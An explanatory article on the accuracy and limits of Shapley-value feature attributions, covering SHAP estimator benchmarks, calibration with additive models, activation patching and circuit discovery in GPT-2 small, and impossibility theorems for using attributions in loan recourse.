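Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't need background rows. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Chen and colleagues class it as a biased approximation to conditional replacement. For example, if a tree splits only on x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the method gives x₂ zero, while true conditional replacement gives each feature an equal share. An auditor looking for proxies would therefore miss this one, and repeating the calculation wouldn't help because the method is deterministic.

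A more recent shortcut applies when v(S) is a product of one factor per kept feature. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sum over subsets then becomes an integral of a polynomial in one variable, which can be computed exactly from the polynomial's values at about d/2 points. *QuadraSHAP*, described below, also deals with functions of this kind.

### Error per model call

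Exact methods make it possible to measure the error of sampling estimators. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) did this on texts from four collections, using the same model output and background set for every method. KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically 10% to 43% of that text's largest score, depending on the collection, while the range for a sampling-based SHAP estimator was 16% to 84%. Errors of that size can easily reorder the top words. The comparison left out a fifth collection, IMDB film reviews, because reliable estimates for its long texts would have required far more than 1,000 samples each.

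Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of evaluations. LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples subsets according to their influence on the fit. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the sampled values of v, computes the trees' Shapley values, and adds a correction for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees only to find the largest odd interactions, then fits them by regression under KernelSHAP's constraints.

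Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with roughly 100 evaluations of v per feature. The table shows the mean squared errors they report, each divided by the error of order sampling on the same problem.

| Problem | Features | Evaluations | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT (a language model) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
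| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| NHANES (a health survey) | 79 | 5,864 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, although RegressionMSR beat it on the language model. On the crime data, boosted trees without RegressionMSR's correction had about nine times the error of RegressionMSR and about twice that of plain order sampling. Without a correction, the error may not fall to zero however many evaluations the user runs, because the trees may be unable to represent v.

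All of these methods fix their sampling plan before evaluating any subsets. ShapleyOG, published in November 2026, instead uses the results so far to fit a probabilistic model of v, a Gaussian process. At each step it evaluates the complementary pair of subsets that should most reduce the model's uncertainty about the Shapley values. Rundel and colleagues tested it on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP, and it reached the same accuracy with as few as about half the evaluations. Other methods did better on a few problems with 20 or fewer features.

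Choosing subsets also takes time. When one evaluation of v takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. When it takes 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG has the lower error for the same total time. Even a model that takes only a millisecond per prediction needs 0.1 seconds per evaluation if each v(S) averages over 100 background rows processed one at a time.

### Additive models as a calibration test

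A benchmark of estimators needs a known answer, and additive models provide one without any special algorithm. Suppose f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Under marginal replacement, v(S) consists of c, the actual terms of the kept features, and the average terms of the removed ones. Restoring feature i swaps the average of fᵢ for its actual value, whatever else is present, so the Shapley value is

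φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean of fᵢ

The mean runs over the background rows. Correlations between features don't affect the formula, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Any deviation from it must come from the estimator, the replacement rule or the choice of background.

Errors from the background are easy to miss. Suppose one term of the model is x₁², with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term's average is 1/3, so at x₁ = 0.5 the correct score is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. Replacing the whole background with a single average row, where x₁ = 0, saves time but gives a score of 0.25. This score has the wrong sign, and sampling more subsets does not correct it.

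The expected answer also has to match the replacement rule, because conditional scores can differ from the formula when features are correlated, even if the estimator makes no error. The test is easy to pass, since KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values from any full-rank set of subsets when v is additive. A pass shows that the pipeline is set up correctly, but not that it samples enough subsets for a model with interactions.

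### Additive explainers on sums of terms

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran a broader version of this test on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. Each had between 2 and 1,024 features, drawn independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and in some formulas up to 95% of the features were unused. The formulas were sums of terms, but a term could combine two or three features, as in log(x₁x₄). Many were therefore not additive in the sense used here. Carmichael and Scheirer compared five methods:

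- SHAP, here KernelSHAP with marginal replacement
- SHAPR, which uses conditional replacement
- LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at random points around the input
- MAPLE, which fits a linear model to the training examples that a tree ensemble treats as most similar to the input
- PDP, or partial dependence, which averages the output with one feature held at its actual value

For each interaction, the evaluation compared the term's value with the sum of its features' scores, pooling terms that shared features. It also added back the averages that SHAP subtracts. Earlier tests skipped this step and treated a linear model's coefficients as the right answer, but SHAP scores are not meant to equal those coefficients.

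SHAP came closest to the true contributions. The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. Some methods often failed to return an explanation because they gave a formula values outside its domain or ran out of memory or time. After Carmichael and Scheirer discarded 16 invalid formulas, SHAP returned explanations for 91% of the rest, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. The methods' average errors therefore cover different sets of formulas. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features rose because it returned explanations for only the simpler of the large formulas.

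Exact marginal Shapley values would have had no error on this test, because their scores within a block of linked terms always add up to the block's value minus its average, which is the quantity that Carmichael and Scheirer checked. SHAP's growing errors must therefore come from estimation or numerical problems, such as too few subsets for the larger formulas, and aren't evidence that Shapley values can't handle interactions. Because the test checks only each block's total, it can't show whether a method divides an interaction sensibly among its features.

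LIME's estimate of a feature's contribution can be wrong even without interactions. The study multiplied each of LIME's coefficients by the feature's value to get a contribution. A straight line that follows x² closely around x = 0.5 has a slope of 1, so the contribution would be 0.5, twice the true value of 0.25.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between each method's scores and the true contributions, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are orthogonal.

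| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston house prices, sum of curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| FICO credit applications, sum of curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | not run |
| Handwritten digits, 120 pixels, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

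Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP. On real data, this is partly because the features are correlated, so the correct values for SHAPR's conditional replacement differ from those in the benchmark. On the synthetic formulas, the features were independent and both methods had the same target, so SHAPR's larger errors there reflect poor estimation.

### Newer tests with delays, noise and correlation

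In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (October 2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on predictions of flight delays. They generated 180,000 synthetic flights from clusters of real ones and trained boosted trees on most of them. Their baseline, AddCBR, predicts a delay from the three most similar flights, then divides the prediction among the features in proportion to each feature's value times its global importance in the boosted trees. On a measure of ranking agreement with a maximum of 1, SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844.

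The gap of 0.008 is small compared with the standard deviations of almost 0.04, and the baseline, AddCBR, fails the calibration test. In the courier example, the correct scores relative to the reference order were 9 minutes for distance and 8 for stops. Even with the model's true coefficients as importance weights, AddCBR would divide the whole 32 minutes into 17.5 for distance and 14.5 for stops. Its scores also depend on where each feature's zero is set. The experiment therefore measures how much SHAP and LIME resemble AddCBR, and the gap is weak evidence that either is more accurate.

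The additive formula shows which changes to the data should affect the scores in a test. If the model stays the same, changing the correlation between features should not change a feature's marginal score, but changing how often the feature takes each value should. For the model f = x₁, an input with x₁ = 1 scores 0.5 if half the background rows have x₁ = 1, but 0.1 if 90% do. Label noise doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the scores only by changing the trained model.

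*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods to decision trees, using 24 synthetic datasets that varied in noise, correlation and class balance. Each dataset had two features, and the label was either the XOR of both or the NOT of the first, with 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels flipped. LIME and a similar local surrogate gave too much importance to the second feature when the label was the NOT of the first. Tree Interpreter, which splits a tree's prediction into contributions from each feature, was the most sensitive to noise. The three SHAP estimators gave very similar scores.

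The agreement among the SHAP estimators is little evidence of how accurate they are when they have to sample, because two features have only four subsets and an estimator can evaluate them all. The comparisons with the declared answers are also hard to interpret. For NOT, Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of the unused feature equal to its correlation with the used one, which penalizes any method that describes the model alone. When noise flipped half the labels in one NOT dataset, the trained tree relied entirely on the second feature, according to its built-in importance measure, so a faithful explanation of that tree would have counted as wrong.

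### Checking an estimate

A user can run most of the necessary checks without a published benchmark:

1. Fit an additive model to the same columns and explain it with the same software, settings and background. The scores should match fᵢ(xᵢ) minus its mean. If they don't, likely causes are a summarised background, conditional replacement, or a setting that forces small scores to zero. Carmichael and Scheirer switched off such a setting in KernelSHAP because it would have removed far too many features.
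2. Repeat the real explanation with new random subsets but the same background. If v(S) is deterministic, any spread beyond rounding shows that v has interactions and that the estimate hasn't settled. Then change the background rows to see how much the scores depend on them.
3. Double the number of evaluations until the ranking stops changing. Two features whose scores differ by less than their spread across repeats don't have a reliable order. Some software automates this step by stopping when the estimated variance falls below a threshold.
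4. Compare the estimator with exact values on a smaller problem. Letting ten features vary and keeping the rest at their actual values leaves 1,024 subsets, few enough to evaluate in full. The estimator should get a proportionately small share of them, because with all 1,024 it would be exact anyway.

Repeated runs reveal random error but not bias, so a method such as path-dependent TreeSHAP can pass the second and third checks and still be wrong. Checking that the scores add up to the prediction doesn't help much either, because KernelSHAP and order sampling ensure this by construction, even with too few subsets. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments on real data, the rank correlation between how well a method's scores added up to the prediction and how faithful they were ranged from 0.2 to 1.

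For larger problems, a tree model trained on the same data can serve as a test case because Interventional TreeSHAP can compute its exact scores. Both methods must use the same background data and explain the same output, or the comparison will mix estimation error with a difference in how the scores are defined. Where no exact method applies, a long independent run can provide reference scores. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) did this for a problem with 50 players, using 4,000 evaluations per player, or 200,000 in all. The reference scores also contain random error, so the comparison can reveal only errors clearly larger than that.

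## Removing and restoring components inside language models

The procedure for scoring a model's inputs also works on its internal parts. A language model such as GPT-2 consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Researchers replace the output of one of these components, called its activation, and record how the model's answer changes. They do this to find the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the components and connections that produce it. Unlike scoring inputs, this requires access to the model's internals.

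The replacement values usually come from a second run of the model. The clean run uses a prompt that brings out the behaviour. For example, in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted run uses a similar prompt that doesn't, such as the same sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John". A common measure of success is how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".

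Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs that component. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. These are leave-one-out and add-one-in, with the corrupted run as the reference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, used AND and OR circuits to show that the two tests can find different components. (Their paragraph on OR twice prints "denoising" where the argument needs "noising".)

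### A toy circuit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine both gates in one small circuit:

- B₁ = A₁ AND A₂
- B₂ = A₃ OR A₄
- C = B₁ + B₂

Suppose every A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Then C is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Component changed | C after noising | Loss | C after denoising | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
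| A₁ or A₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A₃ or A₄ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B₁ or B₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses the OR inputs, as leave-one-out did on a single gate, and denoising misses the AND inputs, as add-one-in did. Both tests detect the inputs to the sum. Denoising B₁ works even though A₁ and A₂ stay corrupted, because B₁'s clean activation contains their combined result.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. In the toy circuit, the interactions are the same as for the single gates: 1 for AND inputs, −1 for OR inputs and 0 for the inputs to the sum.

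### Why some searches find one OR input

Tools for finding circuits usually rely on noising, but they don't all test components separately. ACDC, a greedy search, tests connections (edges) one at a time, but if noising an edge barely changes the output, that edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. In the toy circuit, noising A₃ changes nothing, so A₃ stays corrupted. B₂ then depends on A₄ alone, so noising A₄ lowers the output by 1 and the search keeps A₄. If ACDC had tested A₄ first, it would have kept A₃ instead.

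Edge attribution patching, or EAP, is faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output in the clean run. In one of Chen, Zhu and colleagues' examples, each gate is a function of x, the sum of its two inputs. AND is max(0, x − 1), and OR is 1 − max(0, 1 − x). In the clean run x is 2, where AND has a slope of 1 and OR is flat. EAP therefore estimates a loss of 1 for each AND input and 0 for each OR input. It never removes A₃, so it never reaches the state in which A₄ is essential. In the corrupted run x is 0, where AND is flat and OR has a slope of 1.

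A third tool, Edge Pruning, learns weights for all edges at once and is optimized to match the model's output with few edges. It keeps one input to an OR and drops the other, because matching the output requires only one. The starting weights determine which input it keeps.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is corrupted, and complete if it includes all the important paths. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how much of the behaviour remains. The table shows the results of both tests for different sets of inputs in the toy circuit, with the edges into C left in place.

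| Inputs in the circuit | C from the circuit alone | C after removing the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ (greedy noising) | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ (greedy denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂ (noising with gradients) | 1 | 1 |
| A₃, A₄ (denoising with gradients) | 1 | 1 |

The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge, every additive edge and one edge from each AND gate. These rules treat each gate as if it fed directly into the output. In the whole toy circuit, cutting only the two edges into C is enough to reduce the output to 0.

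Greedy noising can therefore produce a faithful circuit that leaves out a working alternative. In a related result, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves under simplifying assumptions that if two sets of edges overlap little and make matching contributions to a task, each set gives a faithful circuit. So a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour.

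*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* proposes combining noising and denoising as a remedy. In greedy search, the two effects are added before deciding whether to keep an edge. A₃ then scores 0 + 1 and is kept, as are the other three inputs. For EAP, the two gradient estimates are added, and for Edge Pruning, two sets of weights are learned and averaged. This at most doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of components would take exponentially many runs.

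### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested all three tools on GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The tasks were IOI, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and choosing between "themselves" and "herself" to match an earlier noun. The table shows the model's accuracy on IOI after they removed each circuit. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

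| Tool | Edges removed | Noising | Denoising | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 100 | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| EAP | 100 | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| EAP | 5,000 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 21% | 11% | 11% |

Adding denoising helped EAP most, as expected, because EAP is the only one of the tools that finds no OR inputs by noising. In most rows, denoising alone achieved nearly all of the improvement, but it was less faithful than the other two strategies. The combined method was about as faithful as noising for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP. In an earlier version of the paper, the team conceded that it was hard to show their circuits were better without a significant overall gain in faithfulness, and described the contribution as mainly theoretical.

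The combined method also gave more consistent circuits than noising alone. The team ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the average difference with noising alone was larger by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. This fits the toy example, in which the search order or starting weights determine which OR input the search keeps.

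A small experiment suggests that complete circuits could help with unlearning. The researchers looked for the circuit behind a model's harmful responses to a set of questions, then removed it. The model's accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from 93% to 13% with the combined method, to 29% with EAP, and to 31% with Edge Pruning. They measured only the harmful responses, so the removal may also have damaged other abilities.

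### Sorting edges into gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues label edges by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit. They call an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and additive (ADDER in the paper) if it appears in both. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much of the component's effect on the output remained. They measured the effect as a KL divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

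| Label | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

These values are close to those of ideal gates. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the team labelled each edge by how it behaved in the same kinds of test. The known roles of the attention heads in IOI provide stronger evidence. Edges labelled OR almost always came from heads with the same role, which suggests that they are backup paths or interchangeable. Edges labelled AND usually came from heads with different roles. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word.

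The share of edges assigned to each gate type depended heavily on the search tool. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning labelled about 60% of edges additive and 17% OR, while EAP labelled 43% additive and 25% OR. With ACDC, each gate type made up between 26% and 43%. Additive gates had the largest effect on the output.

These shares also depend on where the two searches stop. If the denoising circuit is too small, it leaves out some additive edges, which then get labelled AND. If it is too large, it includes additive edges that the noising circuit leaves out, and these get labelled OR. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found the least mislabelling when the noising circuit was 3% to 12% larger than the denoising circuit, and they recommend circuits of about equal size. But two circuits of exactly equal size must give equal numbers of AND and OR edges, because each has the same number of edges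 that the other lacks. The ratio of AND to OR edges therefore depends more on the cut-offs than on the model.

Greedy search adds another error. If it tests the toy circuit's inputs in order, noising finds A₁, A₂ and A₄, while denoising finds A₂, A₃ and A₄. A₂ and A₄ appear in both circuits, so they are labeled additive, although one belongs to an AND gate and the other to an OR gate. Recording the two effects separately in a single joint search would avoid this.

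Other functions don't fit the three labels. Changing either input of XOR changes the output under both tests, so both inputs would count as additive. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify XOR, but argue that the three labels cover every edge in the circuits they find. That argument doesn't cover edges that both tests miss. If a component needs two of its three inputs, like the committee that passes a proposal with two votes, changing one input has no effect in either run.

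### Backup heads

In the IOI circuit, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name. The researchers who first mapped the circuit found eight backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backups as leaky OR gates. They cite a 2023 study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's contribution, so noising the original component would still reveal about 30% of it.

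Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for backups by removing the main components and then scoring every other head by how much its effect on the output grows. In the toy circuit, the effect of noising A₄ rises from 0 to 1 once A₃ is corrupted. On IOI, removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

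They also tested completeness in another way, by comparing the effect of removing the name movers from the circuit with the effect of removing them from the full model. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the eight highest-scoring heads. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50. The method also beat random additions in all eight other models they tried, but it beat a stronger control, each model's next most important induction heads, in only five. It also requires the analyst to know which components to remove first.

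Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that real backup heads only partly behave like OR gates. Four of the eight act like name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, as OR inputs would. But three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another backup hurts performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. A single interaction score therefore can't show which component a head is backing up.

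The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely noising and denoising agree. When the corrupted IOI prompt swapped the names, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. One name mover ranked first by denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but twelfth by noising, with an effect of 0.29, so a search based on noising could easily underrate it.

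*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that an apparent backup is often a component that was already opposing the removed one. Suppose one component adds 10 to the output and another reads that signal and subtracts 7. Removing the first lowers the output by only 3, as if a backup had replaced the other 7. But nothing has switched on; the second component has stopped subtracting because the signal it reads is gone. Restoring the first component in a corrupted run would also change the output by only 3, whereas an OR input would have a larger effect under denoising than under noising.

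To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in key neurons of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. A spare should stay inactive until the signal falls far enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This test can't rule out a gentle curve. The team had also chosen units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other units.

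Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models, then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The search recovered almost none of the behaviour in any of the models, though it could have missed a backup spread over far more connections.

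## Using an attribution to make a decision

People often use attribution scores to decide what to do next. Someone refused a loan wants to know which feature to change to get a different answer (known as recourse). A developer or auditor wants to know whether a model relies on a spurious feature, one that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Both uses need the score to imply something about inputs other than the one it explains. For recourse, a positive score for income would have to mean that earning more raises the output. For spurious features, a score near zero would have to mean that changing the feature does not change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite an example of the second inference, in which researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule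 had no effect on patients' survival.

The first inference can fail even for a linear model. In the courier example, if the reference is the average order, a shorter trip than average gets a negative distance score, even though every extra kilometre adds 3 minutes. Someone who knows the average can recover the coefficient by dividing the score by the difference between the trip's length and the average. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether any such rule could work for more flexible models.

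### The impossibility theorems

Their results cover methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference data. For Shapley values, this is the efficiency property.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference to the input, also has them if the model is smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but did not prove one.

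The theorems also require two conditions. First, the feature must be continuous around the input, and at least one reference data point, such as a training example, must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of the ways being compared near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second condition.

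Suppose someone wants to tell from the scores whether the output rises or falls with income near an applicant's current income. They may use any rule, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity is its probability of being right when the output falls. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. The main theorem states that

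specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 1/2 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

The proof starts with a model that depends on one feature. Completeness makes the feature's score equal the output for this input minus the average output. The model's behaviour near the input determines only part of that average, so changing the function further away can produce any desired score. By linearity, adding functions of other features doesn't change this score. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores, so any rule based only on the scores must treat them alike.

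### Three models with the same score

Suppose monthly incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and the applicant earns $5,000. Three lending models award points for income as follows, with straight lines between the listed values:

| Income in thousands | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average | Score at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
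| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

All three models give the applicant 5 points and average 2 points over the population, so the Shapley value of income is 3 in each. Earning another $1,000 would add 5 points in model A, remove 5 in model B and make no difference in model C. We therefore can't tell from the Shapley value whether earning more would help the applicant, or whether the output is sensitive to income near $5,000. A model that gives everyone 5 points has the same output as model C in this range, but its Shapley value for income is 0.

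With marginal replacement, leave-one-out and add-one-in also give 3 for all three models, so the counterexamples work against them as well.

A plain gradient does distinguish the models, since their slopes at $5,000 are 5, −5 and 0 points per thousand dollars. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, while complete and linear methods may not. The gradient can also mislead about larger changes. In model A it is positive, which suggests that raising income would help, but at $8,000 the applicant would get no points.

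A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often such models arise. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They state that the signs disagree at least 28% of the time if the average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. Their proof also requires x to average zero, but the printed statement omits this condition, and without it the claim can fail. For example, with n = 2 and a reference of 0.9, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

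### Tests on trained networks

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables (wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein locations and abalone ages) and three contained images. Average test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

For each network, they took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Raising a feature counted as correct recourse if the average output was higher above the original value than below it. The model counted as sensitive to a feature if the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. They then tried to predict these answers by comparing the attribution scores with 40 thresholds.

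SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular datasets, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, did much better. On images, where each pixel was a feature, every method was close to guessing. The paper shows these results only as curves of true positives against false positives, so it gives no single figure for the gradient's advantage.

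The recourse result is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule was to raise a feature whenever its score exceeded a threshold, which would do no better than guessing even on a linear model with symmetrically distributed features. The result shows that this common way of reading the scores fails, but a rule that also used the feature's average might have done better. The failure in the spurious-feature test is stronger evidence because that test used the size of the score, which is a sensible guide for linear models.

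### Refused loans

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons". Cheon, Friedler and Ustun report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) that lenders typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They tested this practice on three public lending datasets, listing up to four features for each refused applicant. They then checked every possible change to a single feature, excluding changes such as becoming younger.

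Some applicants could not have benefited from any list. With logistic regression on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 22% of refused applicants could not change the decision at all, and 37% needed to change at least two features together. SHAP listed a feature that could reverse the decision on its own for 22.7% of all refused applicants, or 55% of those who had such a feature. The table gives the same figures for the other datasets and for boosted trees.

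| Data and model | Refused applicants with a one-feature remedy | Of these, SHAP's list included one | After removing unchangeable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, logistic regression | 41% | 55% | 72% |
| FICO, boosted trees | 25% | 70% | 81% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74% | 0% | 47% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68% | 1% | 48% |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 72% | 73% | 92% |
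| Give Me Credit, boosted trees | 76% | 75% | 91% |

Much of the failure came from listing features that nobody can change, which is easy to fix. On the German data, the improvement to 47% is not evidence that the scores helped, because only nine features were changeable and a random choice of four would include any particular one 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, the filtered scores probably did carry useful information. This is compatible with the theorems, which concern the worst case and continuous features, whereas Cheon and colleagues had made these features discrete.

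A list with one useful feature can still waste an applicant's time. In these six tests, none of SHAP's lists consisted entirely of features that could reverse the decision without filtering, and between 0% and 23% did with it.

### Where the theorems stop

The theorems don't apply to linear models, because their coefficients can be recovered from the scores. Additive models in general are not exempt, even though Shapley values are exact for them. Models A, B and C, for example, are additive because each depends on only one feature. The score of 3 is the correct contribution of income relative to the average, and the theorems don't contradict that, but the score doesn't show what happens at $6,000.

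A second score, calculated at the new value, would show how much the output changes. Model A's score is 3 at $5,000 and 10 − 2 = 8 at $6,000, so the increase adds 8 − 3 = 5 points. In an additive model, the difference between a feature's scores at two values always equals the change in output, provided the reference data stay the same. Calculating the second score amounts to running the model at the new value.

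*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of when a score helps. It calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the explanation can rule out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction alone would have allowed. The version revised in November 2026 proves that exact marginal SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and for additive models built from such trees. Any finite number of these explanations is also uninformative.

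A SHAP score depends only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained one. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using regions so small that they avoid all those inputs. A tree of known depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, or eight for K = 3, so it cannot do this, and SHAP scores are informative for such trees. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by stating a limit on the model's complexity, although Günther and colleagues stress that an informative explanation may still not be useful. Their definition of "informative" also covers only what a reader can exclude with certainty, and they leave conclusions that are merely very probable to future work.

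*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can both always point towards recourse and change only slightly when the input changes slightly. For an applicant midway between two income ranges that lead to approval, a small change in income determines which range is closer and so reverses the best advice. Among other remedies, they suggest returning several attributions instead of one.

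### Replies and repairs

Lundberg and Lee's argument that Shapley values uniquely satisfy three conditions does not address Bilodeau and colleagues' objection, because the conditions concern how to divide a total. As Sarpong and Commey set them out, the scores must add up to the prediction, a feature whose value matches its reference must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if its contribution to every subset stays the same or grows. These conditions also leave the choice of value function open.

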